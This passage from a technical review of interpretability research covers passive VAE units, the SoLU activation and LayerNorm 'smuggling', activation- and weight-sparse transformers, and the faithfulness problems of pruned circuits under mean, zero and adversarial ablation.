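| DIP-VAE, penalty on means | Low on most sets, falls slightly | Stays low |
| DIP-VAE, penalty on samples | Low, falls slightly | Low on some sets, not on others |

The sixth method, AnnealedVAE, gradually lets more information through the units during training, and its means had very high total correlations. The version of DIP-VAE that penalises the means directly is the clear exception, as expected. Even its low total correlations do not establish independence, because the formula uses only variances and correlations.

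Cheng and colleagues use a two-unit example to show how the two measurements can diverge. The first unit's mean has variance 1, and the second unit's mean is always one tenth of the first. The means are perfectly correlated, so their total correlation is infinite. If the model adds noise with variance 0.01 to the first unit and 1 to the second, the second unit's noise is much larger than its signal, and the correlation between the sampled values is only about 0.1. Their total correlation is then about 0.005 nats, so a penalty on it would be very small.

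They also prove a general version for normally distributed means. If the noise stays between fixed limits, the total correlation of the means can grow without limit while that of the samples stays bounded. To address this, they add a penalty on the noise that keeps the samples close to the means. In their experiments, this gave means with much lower total correlation.

### Unused units account for most of the rise

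The second unit in that example is one that the model has practically stopped using. Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, argue that such units explain the rise in general. They divide a VAE's units into three types:

- An active unit has little noise, so its samples nearly equal its means.
- A passive unit has a mean close to 0 and a standard deviation close to 1 for every image, so its samples are almost pure noise.
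- A mixed unit is active for some images and passive for others.

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) defines passive units partly by the fact that the decoder ignores them. A stronger penalty makes more units passive, because switching a unit off is the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

Bonheme and Grzes tested the explanation on 9,000 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had released. The means were more correlated than the samples when all units were included, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers removed the passive units. For β-TCVAE on a noisy version of dSprites, the total correlation reached about 2 nats with all units and stayed below 0.04 nats without the passive ones.

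A passive unit's mean can be strongly correlated with those of other units because correlation ignores scale. Dividing a unit's values by a thousand leaves all its correlations unchanged. Training makes the means of passive units small but does not push them to be uncorrelated.

This makes the rising correlation of the means poor evidence that the penalty relocates information inside a VAE. If the penalty had moved information into correlated patterns among the units that the decoder uses, the active units would have become more correlated too. An ablation supports the same conclusion. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) reports that when Burda and colleagues removed the inactive units from their models in 2016, the models' log-likelihood on test data changed by less than 0.06 nats.

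### What the passive units still contain

However, the means of the passive units still carry some information about the true factors. Bonheme and Grzes trained simple classifiers to predict these factors from different groups of units. Classifiers trained on the passive units' sampled values did no better than random guessing. Those trained on the means did better, and their accuracy increased with the strength of the penalty.

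Clapham and colleagues studied passive units in 180 models, plus a β-VAE that they trained on dSprites. The β-VAE had 128 units, far more than it needed, and 118 of them became passive. A linear classifier given only the means of those 118 units identified the shape 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding the passive units, scaled up to match the active ones in size, raised accuracy over the active units alone by 7 points for the object's size, 8 for its orientation and 18 to 22 for its position.

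Such gains show that a predictor trained on the means could use units that the VAE's decoder ignores. The gains need not come from new information, though. A linear classifier can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it may benefit from a passive unit that holds, say, the square of an active one.

As in Minimal CBMs, the noise limits the information that a unit's sampled value can carry. If the noise has a constant standard deviation σ, the limit is ½ ln(1 + Var(μⱼ)/σ²) nats. Researchers commonly call a unit inactive if the variance of its mean is below 0.01. Since σ is about 1 for a passive unit, its sampled value can carry at most about 0.005 nats. Clapham and colleagues confirmed that classifiers given the passive units' samples instead of their means fell to chance. Without the noise, this limit does not apply, and a predictor can recover a faint signal by giving it a large weight.

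The effect was larger in identifiable VAEs, a variant whose encoder also receives a label. On photographs of toys, accuracy at predicting the type of toy was 63.8% from the active units alone and 96.7% with the rescaled passive units added. Much of this gain may come from the label, but the passive units also improved predictions of factors unrelated to it. On dSprites, for instance, accuracy on the object's size rose from 41.0% to 51.2%.

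Clapham and colleagues suggest that earlier research missed this content because it evaluated samples, but Locatello and colleagues computed their disentanglement scores from the means. A more likely reason is that such scores are not designed to detect faint signals. The FactorVAE score, for example, excludes units whose variance is below 0.05.

Bonheme and Grzes advise anyone building a predictor on top of a VAE to remove the passive units first. Otherwise, the predictor may use units that look dead in any plot of their values.

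### Whether later predictors benefit

A predictor could have access to disentangled units and gain nothing from them. Locatello and colleagues compared accuracy after training on 100 examples with accuracy after training on 10,000. If disentanglement makes a task easier to learn, models with high disentanglement scores should lose less accuracy when trained on fewer examples. They found no reliable sign of this, but their only task was to recover the factors from the representation.

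van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, chose a harder task. It resembles a type of intelligence test in which a person sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and must pick the picture that completes the pattern. In each row, one to three factors stay the same, such as the colour or the size. The researchers trained 360 representations and then 3,600 reasoning networks on top of them. Networks with more disentangled representations learned faster and needed fewer examples. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment and found that the benefit appears only when examples are scarce.

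The advantage may come partly from how easily a simple model can read the factors, as well as from their separation. Van Steenkiste and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far disentanglement scores also measure this ease of reading. The images could be reconstructed accurately from most of their representations, so the information the networks received probably differed more in its arrangement than in its content.

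Faster learning also doesn't show that a trained network relies on its colour unit to solve a puzzle about colour. Swapping that unit's value between pictures, as Zabounidis and colleagues did with concepts, would test this.

### Correlated factors and new combinations

The penalties assume independent factors, but real factors are often correlated. If most of the red objects in the training images are balls, accurate units for "red" and "ball" are correlated too, so a penalty on total correlation discourages the correct solution. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) reports lower disentanglement scores for the β-VAE when the factors are correlated in training. Correlated representations may also make later predictions less fair, a concern for which Bonheme and Grzes cite a 2021 paper by Träuble and colleagues.

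Such a model can also draw the wrong object. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) tested models on combinations of colour and shape that were missing from their training images. The standard models usually got the colour right but often drew the shape paired with that colour in training. Their output thus depended on an association between colour and shape, which a disentangled model would have treated separately.

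Even perfectly separate units do not prevent this kind of failure. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) skipped the encoder and trained a network to draw a spot from its horizontal and vertical coordinates, which they supplied in separate units. No training image had a spot in a square region in the middle, although every horizontal and every vertical position appeared in other images. A network that handled the two coordinates separately could have filled this gap, but theirs did not.

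Instead, when asked for one spot in the missing region, the networks drew several at once, at positions from the training images that shared either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate with the requested one. The networks had apparently memorised images and were overlaying the closest matches. Liang and colleagues measured how separate the two coordinates remained in each layer and found that later layers gradually mixed them.

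The coordinates were the network's only input, so no information bypassed the readable units. The later layers applied the wrong rule to them, much as a CBM with perfect concepts can still learn the wrong label predictor. The networks did much better when the researchers forced them to represent each coordinate separately in the image itself, either by changing the architecture or by choosing suitable training images.

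Other evidence on new combinations is mixed. According to Liang and colleagues, studies by Montero and colleagues in 2021 and 2022 concluded that how well a model handles new combinations can be largely unrelated to how disentangled its representations are. But *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) cites earlier work on CLIP in which models with more disentangled representations were more accurate on unfamiliar pairings of objects and attributes.

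These findings are compatible if some form of separation is necessary but not sufficient. The 2026 paper argues that to handle every new combination perfectly, a model must represent an input as a sum of separate components, one for each concept, in perpendicular directions. Rotating the whole layer keeps the components separate and perpendicular, but it can spread every concept over all the units. A model could therefore meet this requirement without having a single readable unit.

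## A language-model experiment: an activation function that made neurons readable

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic redesigned a family of language models to make their units easier to read. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they replaced the activation function with one that favours concentrating a feature in a single unit. More units then had a clear meaning, and the models performed about as well as before. But some of the computation seemed to have moved into weak activations that a person studying the units would tend to overlook. This is the clearest reported case of relocation, although part of the evidence is informal. It resembles the gap in a VAE, where the decoder trains on sampled values but researchers usually read the means.

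A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a set of weights, applies the activation function, and multiplies the results by a second set of weights. The units between the two sets of weights are called neurons. Before this study, Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding these neurons, especially in the first MLP layer.

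### How SoLU favours single neurons

Many language models use an activation function called GeLU, which is roughly *x* × sigmoid(1.7*x*). The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as *x* grows, so GeLU keeps large positive values and shrinks negative ones towards zero. It treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

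The softmax divides a total of 1 among the neurons. A neuron whose input is much larger than the others' gets nearly all of it and keeps most of its value, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.79, 0, 0, 0). When several neurons have similar inputs, they split the total and their values shrink, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over many neurons comes out weak. Superposition depends on spreading features over many neurons, so SoLU should discourage it.

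Models with SoLU and no other change performed about as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a step called LayerNorm after the activation function, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. With this step, models of every size tested, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), matched ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. They were somewhat better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent trend across other tests.

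### What LayerNorm puts back

LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average from every value and divides by the standard deviation:

LN(z)ᵢ = (zᵢ − mean(z)) / sd(z).

Each neuron also has a learned multiplier and offset, which the example below omits. A layer whose values are all small has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it makes them larger again.

| | Feature spread over four neurons | Feature concentrated in one |
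|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU, where people look | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| After LayerNorm, where the model reads | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |

For the first input, the SoLU values have an average of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so 0.44 becomes (0.44 − 0.19)/0.25 = 1, and the spread-out pattern is restored exactly. Someone looking at the SoLU values sees a largest activation 8.6 times as big in the concentrated case as in the spread-out one, but the largest values the next weights receive differ only 1.7-fold, and the two final vectors have the same length. GeLU alone would have given largest values of about 4.00 and 0.85, a ratio of 4.7. In this example, the spread-out pattern therefore ends up relatively stronger than it would in an ordinary model.

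The formulas show why. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the values share, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x)).

On the right-hand side, no neuron suppresses any other before LayerNorm, so the softmax's division changes the values people read but has almost no effect on what the layer passes on.

SoLU still affects the computation, because the exponential exaggerates differences between neurons that are active together. Suppose a layer has eight neurons, with the first four at zero and the last four holding the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The gap after LayerNorm between the neurons at 1 and those at −1 is about 2.5. Raising the first neuron to 4 shrinks that gap to about 0.04. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU creates two tiers of features, in which those with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and those spread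 across several neurons have a large effect only when no dedicated neuron is active.

### The rating study

Elhage and colleagues measured readability by having some of the paper's authors judge individual neurons. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 text passages in which the tokens that activated it most strongly were highlighted. The rater spent one to two minutes looking for a single rule for when the neuron activated, such as on the word "apple" or on any phrase about music. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, the raters judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model with LayerNorm, in random order and without knowing which model a neuron came from.

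| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% interpretable | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The difference at 64 layers is about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce. The gain in the smaller models is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared at all four sizes. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the largest model benefited less. Its neurons may represent subtler concepts that take more than two minutes to recognise, or something about training very deep models may weaken SoLU's effect.

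They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but kept the ordinary activation function. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the other two models. The extra LayerNorm alone may account for some of the gain, although 60 neurons allow only a rough estimate. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* offers some outside support for the role of the activation function, because training models with different activation functions raised the scores of its automated explanations.

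One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, found a larger effect than the other two. This rater judged about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the others, and all three judged about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. SoLU shrinks weak activations in the values that raters see, so a strict rater would find fewer exceptions in SoLU neurons.

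A neuron's top examples show only what it responds to when strongly active. After further experiments, Elhage and colleagues came to doubt that this is a good guide to the rest of its behaviour, at least when a design pushes strong activations to be clean, as SoLU does. The ratings therefore support the narrower claim that more neurons have one clear meaning when strongly active.

Some of the readable neurons affect the output as their labels suggest. In a one-layer model, LayerNorm aside, researchers can read a neuron's effect on every possible next token directly from the weights. One neuron responded to base64, an encoding that turns data into random-looking strings of letters and digits. Its weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words.

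### The "left" and "right" neuron

If LayerNorm restores features that are spread across neurons, a neuron's activations should be harder to interpret after LayerNorm than before. Elhage and colleagues compared examples at many levels of activation. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, they found many more unrelated examples after LayerNorm, especially at weaker activations.

One of the researchers then chose a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Weak activations after LayerNorm were much more likely to come from unrelated text than weak activations before it. He knew which group each example came from, and he examined only one neuron. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but consider the effect too striking to be an illusion.

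They conclude that LayerNorm lets the network "smuggle" spread-out features past SoLU. The count is consistent with this, but it shows only that the values the model reads are mixed, not how much the weak ones affect the output. There is indirect evidence that they do affect it, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm restored them. A more direct test would set the weak activations to zero before LayerNorm and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. To show relocation in the strict sense, researchers would also have to find the same features in an ordinary model and trace where SoLU moved them.

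Elhage and colleagues still regard SoLU as an improvement, because it let them understand many more features. But they warn that someone who looked only at the SoLU values could get "a false sense that one understands all the features". SoLU is quite useful to a researcher who wants to discover some of what a model has learned, but an auditor who has to establish that a model does *not* use some piece of information may be worse off, because the features that remain unexplained are now harder to see.

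### Other explanations for the recovery

LayerNorm may also have restored performance simply by making training easier, which is why Elhage and colleagues originally added it. SoLU can make activations tiny. If 4,000 neurons have similar inputs, each keeps only about 1/4,000 of its value, and the weights that follow have to compensate.

LayerNorm after the activation function also helps models without SoLU. *NormFormer* (Shleifer, Weston and Ott, 2021) added it, along with a few other changes, to models with GeLU. The gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, had been much larger in early layers than in late ones, and the changes evened them out. In a model with 125 million parameters, perplexity improved from 16.37 to 15.88. Removing only this LayerNorm raised it to 16.14.

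That last step is a difference of 0.016 nats per token. In Elhage and colleagues' models, a 5% change in size changed the loss by roughly 0.01 nats, so a model that performs as if it were 30% to 50% smaller has a loss something like 0.07 to 0.14 nats higher. The usual benefit of LayerNorm is thus only a fraction of what it restored in the SoLU models. The comparison is rough, because the models and data differ and SoLU's tiny activations may give LayerNorm more to fix. Multiplying all of SoLU's outputs by one fixed number could help separate the explanations, because it would correct their overall scale without boosting inputs on which the whole layer is weak. If performance still recovered, easier training would be the better explanation. Elhage and colleagues say only that smuggled features are at least part of the reason.

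The performance figures may also overstate the recovery. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, with a trained linear map between them. Feeding SoLU layers into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much the hidden layers can hold, in a way that ordinary test scores don't easily reveal. If so, the SoLU model has lost some information that an ordinary model keeps. But the SoLU layers could also hold the same information in a form that a linear map translates poorly. The models were also small, with only three or four layers.

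### Stricter limits on activity

SoLU leaves weak activations in place, where LayerNorm can amplify them. Later designs set weak activations to zero. In the most extreme case, Anthropic researchers trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that this eliminated superposition, but many neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

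The paper explains the result with a small calculation. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each determine the next token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or does not.

- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82 nats.
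- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though superposition is impossible with a single neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would give every neuron in a language model a single meaning under the usual training loss. However, their example depends on having fewer neurons than features. With one neuron per feature, the loss would be zero and sharing neurons would not help. It is unclear whether a language model could ever have enough neurons for all the features worth representing.

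Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, limited the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Most layers keep only the 64 largest values and set the rest to zero, while the last two layers have no limit. The table compares their 24-layer models with ordinary ones. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, on which guessing scores about 25%, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

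| Hidden units | Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Ordinary | 11.76 | 56.3% | 31.6% |
| 1,024 | TopK | 14.96 | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| 2,048 | Ordinary | 9.33 | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | TopK | 11.63 | 32.6% | 35.1% |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as competitive, which is fair for LAMBADA but not for ARC-Easy, where the TopK models are only slightly better than guessing. The higher perplexity corresponds to an increase in loss of more than 0.2 nats per token.

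Each unit in the limited layers responded to a narrower range of tokens than in the ordinary model. Adding a constant to a single "work" unit made the model write about work, though not very coherently. Selectivity dropped sharply in the last two layers, and exempting those layers from the limit improved performance. In an eight-layer model, perplexity was 19.40 with the limit everywhere, 17.06 with one layer exempt and 16.13 with two, compared with 14.67 for the ordinary model. We would expect this if the exempt layers took over computation that the others could no longer do. But exempting any layer gives a model more capacity, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that computation moved.

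Even under a strict limit on active units, the constrained layers can also carry a lot of information. The choice of which 64 units out of 1,024 are active can alone carry about 340 bits, while identifying one token from the models' vocabulary takes 15. The active units' values are also continuous, so they can leak information just as soft concepts do.

Widening the layer can reduce the harm done by a strict limit on active neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer in their main model had 8,192 neurons, with at most eight active for any token. They scored readability by having a language model describe each neuron from its top examples, then use that description to predict which new examples would activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5.

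| Model | Neurons per layer | Readability score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, with the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone helped little, so most of the gain came from the limit on activity. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the loss of the narrower ordinary model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in models whose weights are mostly zero, some activation sparsity helps but too much worsens the trade-off between capability and readability.

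Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the model used its readable neurons. Given a story about a hungry boy looking for something to do, it predicted "eat" with a probability of 98%. Zeroing all but 11 MLP neurons preserved 95% of that probability. Zeroing only those 11 still left about a fifth of it, so other neurons or the attention layers could partly produce the answer without them. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve at least 95% of the original probability, and the median was 12. The tests restricted only MLP neurons, so they reveal little about what the attention layers compute.

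They then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. It reproduced the sparse layer's output fairly closely, but its neurons were mixed again. Each drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and one combined words for body parts with expressions of time. Nearly the same computation can therefore run in readable or unreadable neurons, depending on how many neurons the layer has and how many can be active at once.

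## Weight-sparse language models and the circuits pruned out of them

Designers can also make units easier to read by limiting their connections instead of their activity. A neuron in an ordinary transformer takes input from every number in the hidden state, so the model can easily spread a concept over many units. When each neuron can take input from only a few numbers, spreading a concept uses up connections that the model needs for other things.

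Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025; ICML 2026). They trained language models in which almost all the weights are zero, then removed everything that a given task didn't need. The remaining part, called a circuit, was sometimes small enough to draw in full.

This work raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the sparse model still computes things that someone reading its units would miss. The other is whether the circuit pruned from it correctly describes what the model does. The circuit could be misleading even if the model is quite readable.

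### Training and pruning

The models are small transformers that write Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A second, milder limit lets about a quarter of the units be active at once. It applies to what each layer reads from and writes to the hidden state, but the hidden state itself can be dense.

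One part of the model, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, has no limit on its weights. It adds directly to the scores for the next token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise which token usually follows which. The table is a side channel by the earlier definition, but it is easy to check because it depends only on the most recent token. It therefore can't help with a task whose two versions end in the same token.

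The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and single points where a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state, and the edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

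The search gives every node an on/off switch and adjusts the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. It replaces the activation of each node that is off with that node's average over the training data (mean ablation). The usual target is a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. A last step rescales the circuit's output scores to correct its confidence, though the researchers say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

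The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar training loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips work best on dense blocks of numbers. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### How one model closes a string

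The clearest circuit handles quotation marks. Given `print("hello`, it determines whether the model outputs `")` or `')`. It works in two steps, the first in an early MLP layer and the second in one attention head ten layers later.

| Part of the circuit | After a double quote | After a single quote |
|---|---|---|
| "Quote detector" neuron, at the opening quote | Positive | Positive |
| "Quote type" neuron, at the opening quote | Positive | Negative |
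| Where the attention head looks from the last token | The opening quote | The opening quote |
| What the head copies to the last token | A positive value | A negative value |
| Token that becomes more likely | `")` | `')` |

The head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components, the two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 edges in total, so 32 of their connections are not used for this task and may serve others.

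The OpenAI researchers checked what the nodes do on the rest of the training data. One node, which they chose because it was unusually clean, was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero everywhere else. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though much less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model no matter how few connections it has, or that much wider models might eliminate it.

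A node can also carry information in its exact value. When the researchers restricted every node in a circuit to two levels, as rounding does to a concept, the circuits for many tasks still worked, but some didn't. For example, one node that tracks how deeply lists are nested needs three levels: outside a list, inside one list and inside two. Its meaning is still clear, so a value with several levels doesn't necessarily hide anything, but a description of only when the node is active would be incomplete.

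The researchers also used a sparse model to examine a dense one, training the sparse model together with maps that translate between the two models' hidden states. After a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's quote-type unit to "single" and translated that change into the dense model's hidden state. The dense model then became much more likely to produce a single quote. This suggests that the dense model also stores the quote type, but in a direction spread across many of its units.

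### Keeping the circuit, then deleting it

Mean-ablating every node outside the circuit leaves the task loss at the target, so the circuit is sufficient for the task. The model also needs at least some of the circuit's nodes, because its performance on the task collapses when only the circuit is deleted.

Passing both tests doesn't establish that the model uses the circuit as the diagram suggests. Suppose the full model solves a task with 20 nodes, but five of them can also solve it by a different method when every other node is fixed at its average. Those five pass the first test, and they pass the second because the original method also needs them. Deletion can also understate a circuit's importance, since other parts of a model sometimes compensate for the loss.

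A more demanding test is to use the circuit to predict a mistake by the full model. The researchers did this with a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects open brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. If the full model works the same way, lengthening a nested list should dilute the average and lead the model to treat the list as flat. The full model did make this mistake, and its errors varied with the strength of the averaged signal. It also made the opposite mistake, treating a flat list as nested when a comment before it contained an unmatched bracket.

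These results are better evidence about the full model than either ablation test. But dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The dense models may use the same method, or long lists may also be hard for models that use other methods.

The diagram of this circuit also leaves out a good deal. It has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers had removed 11 attention channels and 48 neurons by hand as redundant and rescaled two values to compensate. They checked one of these simplifications over the whole training data. Replacing a node's value with a scaled copy of an earlier one raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for zeroing the node. The copy therefore captured roughly five sixths of the node's contribution, and the diagram omits the rest.

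*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges that its circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter standard. Causal scrubbing requires, among other things, that a node outside the circuit can take any value it has on other text, not just its average, without affecting the task. This requirement was much harder to satisfy in early trials.

### Circuits that the model does not use

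By February 2026, Jacob Drori had repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple English stories. His sparse models usually had smaller circuits than his dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. He then compared the circuits with the models they came from and found four signs that the circuits were wrong.

The first came from a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and must continue with "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation is "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning produced a circuit for the nonsense task that had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size is some evidence of whether the model can really do a task. But a 30-node circuit is still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

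Pruning can produce such a circuit because choosing which nodes to keep is a kind of training. There are about 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and pruning searches for one that gives the desired answers. In earlier experiments, similar searches extracted good image classifiers from networks with random weights.

Drori also compared the activity of individual parts before and after pruning:

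| Part | In the full model | In the pruned circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head, pronoun task | Looks mainly at the name | Looks equally at every token |
| Node in a task with two names | Positive on men's names | Negative on women's names |
| Another node in that task, at the last token | Does not depend on the first name | Indicates the gender of the first name |
| Node in a task about question marks | Does not distinguish questions | Negative on questions |

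A pruned circuit can succeed by a different method from the full model's. After pruning, the attention head no longer selects the name. It averages over all the tokens, which still passes on the name's gender because the only values left to copy are strong on names and nearly zero elsewhere. A person reading this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, although the full model does find it.

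The fourth sign came from new prompts. In the two-name task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and must choose the pronoun for the first person, "him". Drori pruned only on prompts with one man and one woman. A circuit can also succeed on these prompts by picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. This shortcut always fails when both people have the same gender.

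He ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-gender prompts. The full model chose correctly between "him" and "her" 89% of the time on mixed prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied mainly on the shortcut. The eight-point drop could still mean that the shortcut had a minor influence. If so, pruning may have made a small part of the computation look like the whole explanation.

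One possible cause is the LayerNorm before the output, which can amplify weak signals, as it did in the SoLU models. Suppose the final hidden state has a size of 10, and ten nodes each push it by 1 towards the right answer. If a circuit keeps one of those nodes and little else, the size may fall to about 1. LayerNorm would then make that node's push ten times as strong as before, or about as strong as all ten nodes together in the full model.

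To prevent this, Drori recorded the scaling factors from the full model and reused them in the pruned one. With these frozen factors, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They did better on same-gender prompts in his larger model but worse in the smaller one. He searched for good pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them in all 100 runs, so this difference may partly reflect lucky or unlucky settings.

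The OpenAI researchers used mean ablation, but Drori switched to zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits. He later suspected that the switch had made the circuits less faithful. With mean ablation, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. His results therefore don't prove that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, although OpenAI found them with a similar search. He also ranked the nodes by how much the loss rose when he removed each one alone, and his circuits contained few of the top 20. The missing nodes were often active on nearly all text, and he suspects that many of them just keep the other activations in their normal range.

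He blames the pruning and says the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The results bear on the second of the two questions. In the table, the full model's units do something different from what the circuit shows, but nothing suggests that sparse training moved the computation out of view.

### Cancelling errors and an adversary

Removing everything outside a circuit at once can make important nodes look irrelevant, under both zero and mean ablation. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 1 point, with one node contributing +1, a second +4 and a third −4. If a researcher removes the second and third nodes together, the lead is still 1, so both appear irrelevant. But removing only the second changes the lead to −3, and the model gives the wrong answer. A pruning algorithm can therefore discard important nodes in combinations whose effects cancel.

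The proposed fix is to remove only some of the nodes outside the circuit. If those nodes don't matter, removing any combination of them should give the same answer. A simple version chooses the combination at random. A stricter, adversarial version uses an optimisation algorithm to search for the combination that does the most damage.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of an ordinary dense language model with 67 million parameters into many simple parts. Given "The princess lost", the full model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Pruning with the usual method produced a circuit of just six parts. With everything else removed, this circuit predicted "her" with a higher probability, 0.895.

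One path in the circuit can be interpreted as carrying the gender of "princess" to the next word, and another as signalling that a pronoun might follow the verb "lost". The circuit also worked for "The lady lost". But when an adversary chose which of the other parts to remove, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six parts can produce the right word but can't suppress the paths that would predict other words.

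Testing with random combinations didn't reveal the problem, because the six-part circuit scored even higher on them, at 0.969. A 14-part circuit pruned with random ablation also fell below 0.0005 under the adversary. Pruning against the adversary from the start required 150 parts. The two readable paths were still the main ones in this larger circuit, so the short explanation included real parts of the computation but left out most of what the answer depended on.

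In a second example, the same method misses parts that the full model needs. The model had to close an angle bracket, which it did with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention parts from the full model lowered this to 0.015. Removing the same parts from the circuit, with everything outside it already gone, left the probability near 1.

With enough optimisation steps, the adversary can also make even a reasonable circuit fail by combining tiny effects from parts that hardly matter. Researchers can limit it, for example by requiring it to use one combination for a whole batch of texts. In the tests of the full decomposition, the altered predictions differed from the originals by 0.83 nats after about 20 steps and 40.2 nats after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think their method should be more robust than it is, but they don't want complete robustness, because a description that covered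 every rare combination would be very long.

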